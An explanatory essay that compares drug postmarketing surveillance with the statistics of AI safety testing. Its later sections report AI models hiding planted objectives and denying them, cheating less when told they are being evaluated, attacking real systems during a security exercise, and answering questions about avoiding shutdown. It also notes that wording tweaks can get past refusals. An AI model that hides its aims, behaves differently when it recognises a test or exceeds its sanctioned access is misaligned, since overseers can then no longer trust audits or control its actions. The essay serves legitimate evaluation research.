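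Case reports are well suited to detecting rare, distinctive injuries. A few reports of bowel obstruction soon after vaccination were enough to raise concern about RotaShield. But a heart attack in a 70-year-old with arthritis looks the same whether or not rofecoxib caused it, and most doctors would not think to report it.

If the regulator concludes that the drug probably causes the harm, it usually changes the label. It may add the harm to the list of side effects, advise doctors not to prescribe the drug to certain patients, or require a boxed warning, the strongest warning on an American label. It can also write to doctors, restrict who may prescribe the drug, suspend sales or seek a withdrawal. The decision depends on what other treatments exist as well as on the harm. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes how sales of the leukaemia drug ponatinib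 stopped in 2013 because it caused life-threatening blood clots. Sales resumed two months later because the benefits outweighed that risk for a narrow group of patients.

### Counting the users as well as the cases

In 2009 the FDA began testing a system, later named Sentinel, that uses existing health records instead of relying on people to send in reports. Insurers and hospital groups hold records of who collected which prescription and who later went to hospital. They keep these records on their own computers but convert them to a common format. To answer a question, FDA researchers send the same program to each organisation and get back summary counts.

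A typical study compares people who have just started the drug with people who have just started another treatment for the same condition. The researchers match the groups on age, previous illnesses and other medicines, then count diagnoses over the following months. The records show how many people took each drug and for how long, so the researchers can calculate the rate of each diagnosis in each group.

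Matching cannot remove differences that are missing from the records, and the early studies of rofecoxib users also had this weakness. Hammad and colleagues point out that doctors preferred painkillers of that type for patients likely to have gut bleeding, so users could have more bleeds than other patients even if the drug caused none.

Early work on dabigatran shows the value of these counts and the limits of a quick analysis. Sentinel's pilot version found that new users of warfarin had gut and brain bleeds 1.8 to 2.6 times as often as new users of dabigatran, the reverse of what the reports suggested. But this comparison did not adjust for differences between the two groups of patients. FDA researchers later compared matched groups of warfarin and dabigatran users, more than 134,000 elderly patients in all, from Medicare, the public insurance programme. Those on dabigatran had far fewer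 brain bleeds but 28% more major gut bleeds.

Sentinel's pilot produced clearer evidence about RotaTeq, whose trial had been too small to detect a risk of bowel obstruction much below RotaShield's. In a 2014 study of about 508,000 first doses, Katherine Yih and colleagues compared each infant's risk in the three weeks after vaccination with the same infant's risk a little later, adjusting for age. They estimated 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 infants after the first dose, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 3.2. The interval barely excludes zero, but it rules out a risk close to RotaShield's.

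Sentinel was much less help with montelukast, an asthma and hay fever drug. Spontaneous reports described nightmares, agitation and suicidal thoughts, and by May 2019 the FDA knew of 82 reported suicides among people taking it. A Sentinel study compared montelukast with inhaled steroids and found no increase in hospital treatment for depression or self-harm. But insurance records contain the diagnoses that doctors bill for, and a child's nightmares may never be diagnosed. Someone who dies by suicide at home may not reach a hospital at all. Even with hundreds of thousands of patients, the study could miss most of what the reports described. The FDA still added a boxed warning in 2020, partly because many people with hay fever could take something else.

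Harms that take many years to appear are also hard to detect in records like these, because Americans often change insurers and can no longer be followed when they do.

### How often do regulators act after approval?

In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), Downing, Shah and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted 123 safety events, affecting 71 of the drugs: 3 withdrawals over safety, 61 new or strengthened boxed warnings, and 59 public safety announcements by the FDA. For the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

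Events were about 3.8 times as frequent for psychiatric drugs as for the comparison group, and 2.2 times as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval. Accelerated approval is a faster route for serious diseases that can rely on a stand-in measure, such as tumour size, instead of evidence that patients live longer or feel better. Events were also nearly twice as frequent when the FDA approved a drug close to its own deadline. But drugs it approved in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events, perhaps because their evidence was unusually clear.

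*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025, the FDA had taken at least one safety action on 36 of them, and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. *How safe are new drugs?* (Lexchin, 2014) tracks withdrawals among 528 drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009.

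| Study | Drugs | Actions counted | Drugs affected | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downing and colleagues | 222 new US drugs | Withdrawals, boxed warnings, safety announcements | 71 (32%) | 3 |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 US cancer drugs with accelerated approval | The same, plus ordinary warnings on the label | 36 (69%) | 2 |
| Fan and colleagues | 214 US drugs for rare diseases | Any safety change to the label, suspension or withdrawal | 148 (69%) | 0 |
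| Lexchin | 528 new Canadian drugs | Withdrawals only | 22 (4%) | 22 |

The table does not show that cancer drugs with accelerated approval are twice as likely to prove dangerous as other drugs. In 33 of the 36 cases, the FDA had added ordinary warnings, which Downing and colleagues did not count. The more drastic actions affected at most 12 of the 52 drugs, or 23%, though some of these drugs had been on sale for less than five years. Mooghali and colleagues had no comparison group of cancer drugs with standard approval. Similarly, only 31 of the 214 rare-disease drugs had a boxed warning added or strengthened or their sales suspended, and 23 of those had carried a boxed warning from the start, which the FDA strengthened.

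Researchers interviewed for KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals* drew different lessons from the 71 affected drugs. Joseph Ross, one of the study's authors, used the result to warn against pressure for faster approvals. Caleb Alexander, a drug safety researcher who was not involved in the study, thought it showed the importance of surveillance, and asked what the right number of late discoveries would be.

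The count depends on how many harms a drug has, how hard people look for them and how readily the regulator acts, so it cannot settle this. A country with no surveillance would have a count of zero. Among the cancer drugs given accelerated approval, the FDA later acted on 12 of the 13 whose mandatory follow-up included a safety analysis, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that looking harder helped to find harms. It is also possible that the FDA asked for safety analyses of the drugs it was already worried about.

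Lexchin tried to separate the two explanations. Between 1998 and 2011, the number of reports to the Canadian regulator rose ninefold, while prescriptions only doubled. The share of drugs later withdrawn stayed at about 4% for each five-year group of approvals. He argued that if surveillance was improving, a constant share might mean that review before approval was getting weaker. But each group had only five to seven withdrawals, too few to show a trend, and more reports do not necessarily mean better surveillance. Lexchin acknowledged that choosing between the explanations would require access to the regulator's internal documents.

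A better test is to ask of each discovery whether a feasible trial would have found the harm. It is unfair to fault a trial of 3,000 people for missing an injury that affects 1 user in 10,000. The case against the company and the regulator is stronger if the harm was common, or if there were early warnings, as there were with rofecoxib. The delay before withdrawal also matters. In Canada the median time from approval to withdrawal was just under three and a half years, and 11 of the 22 drugs had never carried a serious safety warning. Doctors had prescribed the hormone calcitonin for 21 years before it left the market over a risk of cancer.

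Judging by the number of withdrawals, premarket trials seldom let through a drug so harmful that nobody should take it. They are much worse at finding every serious risk a doctor would want to know about before prescribing.

### Studies that companies must carry out

After the rofecoxib case, Congress passed a law in 2007 that let the FDA require a study or trial of a drug already on sale if the agency had reason to suspect a serious risk. The FDA could also order label changes and fine companies that did not comply. The law required the agency to build the system that became Sentinel. According to the FDA's page of potential signals, the law also required it to screen its reports regularly and publish its findings each quarter.

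The agency may require a new study only if spontaneous reports and Sentinel cannot answer the question, and it may require a clinical trial only if a study without random assignment would not be enough.

Such a trial of the diet drug lorcaserin found a possible harm it was not designed to look for, as the saxagliptin trial did with heart failure. When the FDA approved lorcaserin in 2012, it required the manufacturer to test whether the drug harmed the heart. About 12,000 people took lorcaserin or a placebo for a median of more than three years. The trial found no excess of heart attacks or strokes, but 7.7% of those on the drug had been diagnosed with cancer, compared with 7.1% on placebo. The difference could be due to chance. But the drug produced only modest weight loss, and in February 2020 the FDA asked the company to withdraw it.

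In the European Union, a company applying to sell a new drug must submit a risk management plan. The plan lists the drug's important known and suspected risks, along with gaps in the evidence, such as its effects in pregnancy or over many years. For each item, the company must say how it will learn more or reduce the danger. Regulators approve the plan and can make its studies a condition of the drug's approval. The list of gaps is especially useful because it records which harms the trials could not have found.

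Requiring a follow-up study doesn't protect patients unless someone does the study. In 2014, Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg reported on 20 drugs that the FDA had approved in 2008 with a total of 85 follow-up studies still to be done. Five years after approval, companies had completed or submitted only about 40% of those studies.

Joshua Wallach and colleagues found similar problems in 2018, when they examined 437 requirements attached to 97 drugs approved from 2009 to 2012. For 30% of the requirements, the public record did not show how far the study had got. About half of the requirements were for animal experiments, laboratory work and similar research, and only 134 were for new clinical trials, patient registries or studies that follow a group of patients over time. Of these 134 studies, 47 had public results, and for 32 of those, the results became public after the original deadline for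 reporting to the FDA. Some companies may have given the FDA their results on time, but doctors and patients still had to wait for them.

Trials after approval are sometimes delayed through no fault of the company, because patients have little reason to join a trial and risk being given a placebo when a doctor can prescribe the drug. But a company whose drug is already selling has little to gain from finishing the trial quickly, and the FDA has been reluctant to use its power to fine companies.

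Companies run many trials of approved drugs voluntarily, mostly to find new uses for them. Skydel, Luxkaranayagam and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, looked at 37 drugs that the FDA had approved without asking for any new clinical studies. They found 600 later trials by the manufacturers and their partners, but only 12% were confined to the use the FDA had first approved. Nearly two-thirds had no comparison group. The median trial had 44 participants, so even if none of them suffered a particular harm, the trial could rule out only rates above about 7%, by the rule of three.

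More recent figures for accelerated approvals also show delays. In September 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by then had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that 35 of these were past their planned completion date. These trials mainly test whether the drug works, but they matter for safety too, because nobody can judge whether a drug's risks are worth taking while its benefit is uncertain. Three months later Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants an accelerated approval.

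## What does a clean pre-release test of an AI model show?

The rule of three applies to AI tests as well as drug trials, with prompts or conversations in place of patients. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to them, we can say with 95% confidence that its rate of harmful answers to such prompts is below about 0.57%, or 1 in 174.

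Testing a model costs much less than testing a drug, so developers can run many more trials. They also need many more, because a popular model may have a billion conversations, whereas about 80 million people took rofecoxib. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 conversations, on average. A test of 10,000 conversations would miss this about 90% of the time, because 0.99999^10,000 is about 0.90. In a billion conversations, the model would do it about 10,000 times.

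| Clean trials | Upper limit on the rate | Cases per billion conversations at that limit | Chance of missing a 1-in-100,000 behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% (1 in 174) | 5.7 million | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% (1 in 3,300) | 300,000 | 90% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% (1 in 33,000) | 30,000 | 37% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 10,000 | 5% |

These figures assume that the trials are independent, that the test conversations resemble real ones, and that the judge, usually another AI model, catches every bad answer. If the judge catches only half, the upper limits double.

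### Which claims can a clean test support?

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out how many clean trials different claims need. (Red-teaming means trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour.) The weakest claim is an upper limit on the harm rate. A clean test of any size supports one, though the limit may be too high to be useful. A stronger claim is that the test would probably have exposed a model with a given harm rate, because such a model would have less than a 5% chance of a clean result. Kaur also asks how much more likely a clean result is from a model with half that rate. By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply their odds for the lower rate over the higher one by this ratio.

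| Claim | Trials needed at a harm rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is below some limit | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| A clean result is twice as likely at half the rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with this rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| A clean result is 10 times as likely at half the rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
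| A clean result is 100 times as likely at half the rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If the harm rate is p, the probability that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. At half that rate, the probability is (1 − p/2)^n, which is about e^(np/2) times as high when p is small. For a clean result to be 10 times as likely at the lower rate, np/2 has to equal ln 10, or about 2.3, so n has to be about 4.6/p. That is 460 trials for a harm rate of 1 in 100 and 460,000 for a rate of 1 in 100,000.

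Kaur compares these numbers with the sizes of eight published test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight are large enough to detect a harm rate of 1 in 100 by the 5% standard, but none is large enough to detect a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model with that lower rate would give no harmful answers on AdvBench 59% of the time, and none on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. Kaur concludes that current suites are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones, and that critics who call safety benchmarks worthless are overreacting.

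The conclusion holds up, but the harm rates are assumptions, since hardly anyone has measured them for current models. Kaur's list also mixes different kinds of test suites. XSTest, the smallest, uses 250 harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench, the largest, is a multiple-choice exam. AdvBench is the largest on the list designed to provoke harmful answers. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, it is too small to support any claim in the table except an upper limit.

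Kaur puts the shortfall in prompts for rare harms at three orders of magnitude, but it is that large only for the most demanding claims. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, AdvBench would need about 58 times as many prompts to meet the 5% standard. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, it would need about 580 times as many to meet that standard, or about 1,800 times as many to make a clean result 100 times as likely at half that rate as at the full rate.

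Developers often want to show that a new model is safer than the last one, and this requires a larger test. Detecting a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 prompts for each model, according to the formula for drug trials with a background rate. With AdvBench, a developer would detect that fall less than a quarter of the time.

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean run of AdvBench carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. But both runs suggest a lower rate, because a model with a rate of 1 in 100 would give about five harmful answers to the 520 prompts. A single failure counts against the model but carries less weight than a clean run only at rates between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375. For rarer harms, one failure outweighs a clean run. A failure also proves that the model can produce the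 harm, a possibility that a clean run cannot rule out.

When a harm is too rare to measure in a test of ordinary size, counting a more common behaviour can help. If the judge also counts borderline answers, the rate rises and may become measurable. FDA reviewers do something similar when they look for jaundice with raised liver enzymes instead of waiting for liver failure. Doctors know roughly how often that combination leads to death or a transplant, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a model that gives borderline answers will go on to do something catastrophic.

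### What counts as one trial?

The obvious unit in a drug trial is the patient, so a hundred blood samples from one patient still count as one patient. In AI testing the unit is less obvious, and developers seldom say which one they used. Kaur reviewed nine documents that developers published about their models between 2023 and May 2025. Only one harm rate in them came with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none came with information about how closely related the trials were. The review predates the much longer system cards of 2026.

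In tests described in Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, the model gave an answer more harmful than a standard refusal to four of 328 prompts. The failure rate per prompt was 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. The rate per answer, which matters more to users, could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

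Test writers often produce many versions of the same request. If a model refuses one version, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little information. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective number of trials = n / design effect

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family of related prompts, and ρ measures how similar the results within a family are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If the 520 prompts of a test come in families of 10 and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the test is equivalent to about 274 independent prompts and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same ρ, the design effect is 3.4, the effective number is about 153 and the limit is about 2%. If ρ is 1, ten thousand versions of one request count as a single trial. The formula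 is an approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the dependence directly when it is large.

The same correction matters for alignment audits. Anthropic's automated audit of Mythos 5.1 had about 4,100 sessions. If those sessions were independent, the upper limit on the rate of a behaviour that never appeared would be about 1 in 1,400. But the sessions came from about 2,100 scenario descriptions. If sessions from the same description always ended alike, the audit effectively had only about 2,100 trials, and the limit would be about 1 in 700.

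Skilled testers make trials even harder to count because they adapt. If someone sends a hundred messages, each based on the model's last reply, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. If every message fails, treating them as a hundred independent trials would give an upper limit of about 3% on the chance that a message succeeds. With one trial, the exact upper limit on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 95%. A second trial requires another tester to start afresh without knowing what the first one tried.

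One campaign can nevertheless provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In an example with invented numbers, Kaur supposes that a tester succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is unsafe, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts provide at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the tester instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio drops from 9 to 1.5. To interpret a clean result, developers therefore need to know how often the method succeeds against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

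### From test prompts to real use

An upper limit applies only to the kind of prompts the testers sampled. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only late in very long conversations, and every test conversation is short. Even a million clean trials would put no limit on the rate of dangerous advice in real use, which would depend on how many people have long conversations. Cerivastatin's trials had the same weakness, because they probably included very few people who also took gemfibrozil.

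Kaur measured how closely the prompts in AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, resemble 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By two measures of similarity in wording and meaning, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This is unsurprising because most people do not ask chatbots for bomb-making instructions. It would be more important to compare the test prompts with requests from people who intend harm, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

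Small changes in wording can also alter a result. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, took 160 harmful requests from a safety test, wrapped each in 20 differently worded instructions without changing the request itself, and gave all the versions to 11 openly available models. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points depending on the wording, and for one it varied by 20. Sometimes changing only the capitalization turned a refusal into instructions for smuggling drugs.

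The results from Stanovsky and colleagues show that benchmark scores are imprecise, but do not support their stronger conclusion that scores do not indicate how a model will behave in use. With a spread of 5 points, a model might refuse 95% of harmful requests in one wording and 90% in another, but it would still differ from one that refuses half. The models tested were small by current standards, and the strongest models of 2026 may be less sensitive to wording. The finding is more serious for rare harms, because 5 points is far larger than the rates of harm that a clean test is supposed to rule out.

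The mismatch can also make a model look worse than it is. Auditors choose scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, so a behaviour that appears in 1% of their sessions may be much rarer among ordinary users. Drug trials can likewise enrol unusually sick patients so that more heart attacks occur during the trial. A drug company can compare its patients' ages and illnesses with those of the people who will take the drug, but there is no agreed list of which features of a conversation affect whether a model misbehaves.

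Training can also make test results a less reliable guide to how a model behaves in use. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

In 2026 Anthropic found that a very large search can miss a case if it leaves out relevant records. After some Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, the company searched about 141,000 test records in which the model might have had internet access and found three such incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had left out a set of records that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found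 no others of similar severity.

### Can small tests predict rare behaviour?

A refusal in a test does not show how close the model came to complying. Models generate their words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a refusal on the first attempt may produce a harmful answer on the five-hundredth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this randomness to predict failures too rare to appear in tests as small as theirs.

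The researchers estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. They could do this by collecting many answers to the same prompt or, with less computation, by reading the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer. Most of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. They found that these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, and extended the trend to larger numbers of prompts.

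To see roughly how the method works, suppose the best prompt in 100 has a success probability of 1 in a million, or 10^−6, and the best in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 10,000, or 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.67 for the best prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for the best in 100,000. That last prompt would succeed about 1.7% of the time, although no prompt in the original test had a realistic chance of working. In practice, the researchers fit a straight line to −log(−log p) against log n for the ten highest probabilities in the test.

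The researchers tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest success probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

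Some forecasts were still very far off. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error was under 2 percentage points, but tiny probabilities matter when a model answers billions of prompts.

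In another experiment, the researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities. They asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. From a small test, they predicted the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points when no instructions in the small test had made the bad choice the likelier one. A model with real tools may act differently from how it answers written questions.

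Jones and colleagues assumed that prompts in real use come from the same source as those in the test. Their largest forecasts covered a thousand times as many prompts as the test, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones would be a millionfold increase. They think the trend would continue that far but could not check. They suggest drawing test prompts from past use or a small trial release, which would help with ordinary users but less with attackers who change their methods.

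Kaur's later analysis helps show what such forecasts contribute. Kaur assumes that developers can run at most 100,000 independent trials, and calculates that for harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, a clean result from a test of that size would be less than twice as likely if the true rate were half as high. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of their 19 substances, so the limit seems low for short, machine-written prompts, though realistic for long sessions with tools. More importantly, Kaur's calculation covers only tests that record success or failure. Forecasts that estimate a probability for each prompt extract more information from the same number of prompts. However, they rely on an extra assumption about how the highest probabilities grow as prompts are added, and a developer can't check that assumption at the scale where it matters.

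### Models with planted flaws

Forecasting works only for a behaviour that testers can name and measure. An alignment audit is also supposed to find hidden aims that nobody has named. To learn whether it can, researchers use a positive control, as drug companies use moxifloxacin in studies of heart rhythm. They train a model to have a hidden flaw, then ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. Kaur notes that developers routinely build models with known flaws, but that almost none report how often their tests catch those flaws.

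Samuel Marks and colleagues published the best-known experiment of this kind in March 2025, as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They deliberately gave a model the aim of getting high scores from reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training, by exploiting flaws in that software. First they trained it on invented documents describing such flaws, including a supposed tendency to give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of the flaws and to hide its aim when asked. The model also began to exploit flaws that were described only in the documents.

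Four teams had three days to investigate, and three of them found the hidden aim. Those three could examine the model's internals and its training data, which contained the invented documents. The fourth team, like many outside testers, could only converse with the model, and it did not find the aim. Three successes in four attempts give a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of 19% to 99%. Since all the teams examined the same model, that interval applies only to this flaw.

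Automated auditors did worse on the same model. In July 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that an AI investigator found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another AI agent pooled findings from many attempts. At a detection rate of 13%, a flawed model would pass a single audit 87% of the time.

AuditBench, a larger benchmark that Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues released in early 2026, has 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and denies it when asked. An AI investigator tried to identify the behaviours with different sets of tools. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Behaviours learned from documents were easier to detect than those learned from example conversations, and additional training against confessing made detection harder. The most useful tools had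 another model write varied prompts for the model under test. Tools for reading a model's internals helped less, and some that worked well by themselves did not help the investigator.

So alignment audits have no single detection rate. An audit that catches a crude planted flaw may miss a subtle one that arose by accident in training. Auditors in these experiments also have reason to expect a flaw. Measuring false alarms would require including ordinary models without telling the auditors which ones they were. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the detection rate for planted flaws will overstate the rate for real ones.

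### An outside review of Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. The previous report had called it "very low", according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the August report's section on misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove any part of the review, but removed nothing.

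The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model that lacks the skill to cause a catastrophe is unlikely to cause one whatever its aims, so this argument holds even if an audit can't detect hidden aims, provided the developer has measured the model's abilities correctly. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

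Jurkovic and colleagues were much more critical of the evidence about the models' aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A drug regulator would call this doubt about assay sensitivity. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

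METR (2026) had already raised this doubt in March, when it reviewed an earlier risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was over how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since the model might recognise tests.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited also becomes weaker as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, covers the danger that AI could speed up its own development. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

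## Which differences between AI models and drugs change what a clean test means?

A drug regulator can act on trial results because several other conditions are already met. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) set out these conditions and ask whether frontier AI meets them. They call the FDA's system "approval regulation", in which a company must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step, such as selling the product.

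| What approval depends on | Drugs | Frontier AI in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed product | One molecule, so researchers can pool thousands of patients | A model that its developer and other companies can modify |
| Known, measurable harms | Decades of data on damage to the liver, heart and other organs | No established early signs of catastrophe, and possible harms that nobody has imagined |
| Visible testing | Companies register trials with the FDA, and hospitals and outside statisticians take part | Companies test in private and document the results unevenly |
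| Control of unapproved products | Doctors, insurers and police make secret sales difficult | Small or foreign developers could work unnoticed, and thieves could copy a model |

Carpenter and Ezell see two main obstacles to drug-style approval for AI. Rules on testing and release would be hard to enforce, and AI lacks the large samples and well-defined risks that drug approval relies on. But they warn readers not to treat their argument as "an impossibility result". Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and under the American law of 1906, the government could act only against products already on sale. AI might also come to meet these conditions. For instance, training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies supplying it could notice an undeclared project.

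Outsiders can now see more of the testing than they could in 2024. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible, along with the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee (METR, 2026). METR assessed the model's ability to do AI research, not its alignment. The arrangement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

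The published record still has gaps that a drug reviewer would not accept. Two Stanford researchers told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra omitted the number of questions in one of the company's internal tests. Without that number, readers cannot calculate a margin of error. The US government also lost a source of information in January 2025, when the president revoked an executive order that had required developers to report some test results.

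### Models that recognise a test

A patient's liver breaks down a drug the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. A model's behaviour depends on the text it receives, so it may act differently in a test that contains clues that the scenario is artificial, such as a suspiciously convenient opportunity to cheat. Training can make a model more likely to notice such clues. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5, one of its 2025 models, mentioned being in a test in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% by the end.

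*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model answered questions about where 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use came from. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading developers did better than its predecessors.

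A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after each session whether they had been in a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of sessions in which the model raised the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that test recognition was becoming rarer.

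Readings of a model's internals can catch some of these silent cases. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings linked the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic does not say whether those choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without this information, a reader can't tell how much less to trust the audit.

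*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested whether models cheat less when told they are being evaluated. The models were given a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Although these figures come from a single task and a couple of days' work, and being told about a test is not the same as working it out, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

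In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers did not control which tasks made the model suspect a test. The more obvious hazards may have been easier both to refuse and to recognise as tests.

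However, a study by Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that models' behaviour changes little when their output includes remarks about being in a test. But according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), experiments that alter a model's internal representation of being tested do change its behaviour. Both findings could be right if the remarks are a poor guide to what determines a model's behaviour.

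A model may also behave worse when it treats a situation as unreal. During a security exercise, Mythos 5 attacked real systems on the internet while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real and let the model continue. It still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. So a mistaken belief that it was in a simulation, if the model held one, does not fully explain the attacks.

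Recognizing a test can therefore bias a model's results in either direction. A clean result may occur because the model recognized the test and behaved well in response. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on one model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

### Why more tests may not help

Suppose a team runs peralice's task 20 times with the sentence about the benchmark included. If Fable 5.2 cheats in 7% of such runs, the team has about a 23% chance of seeing no cheating. In that case, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the cheating rate at 15%. Without the sentence, the model cheats 34% of the time, more than twice that limit. The calculation is correct, but only for runs in which the model has been told about the test.

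A larger test would reveal the 7% rate, but some models might never misbehave in a test they recognise. Suppose such a model recognises a share r of n test sessions. The recognised sessions would have been clean whatever the model does elsewhere, so only the other n × (1 − r) tell us anything, and the upper limit becomes

3 / (n × (1 − r))

| Share of 3,000 clean sessions that the model recognises | Sessions that count | Upper limit on the rate when it does not recognise a test |
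|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

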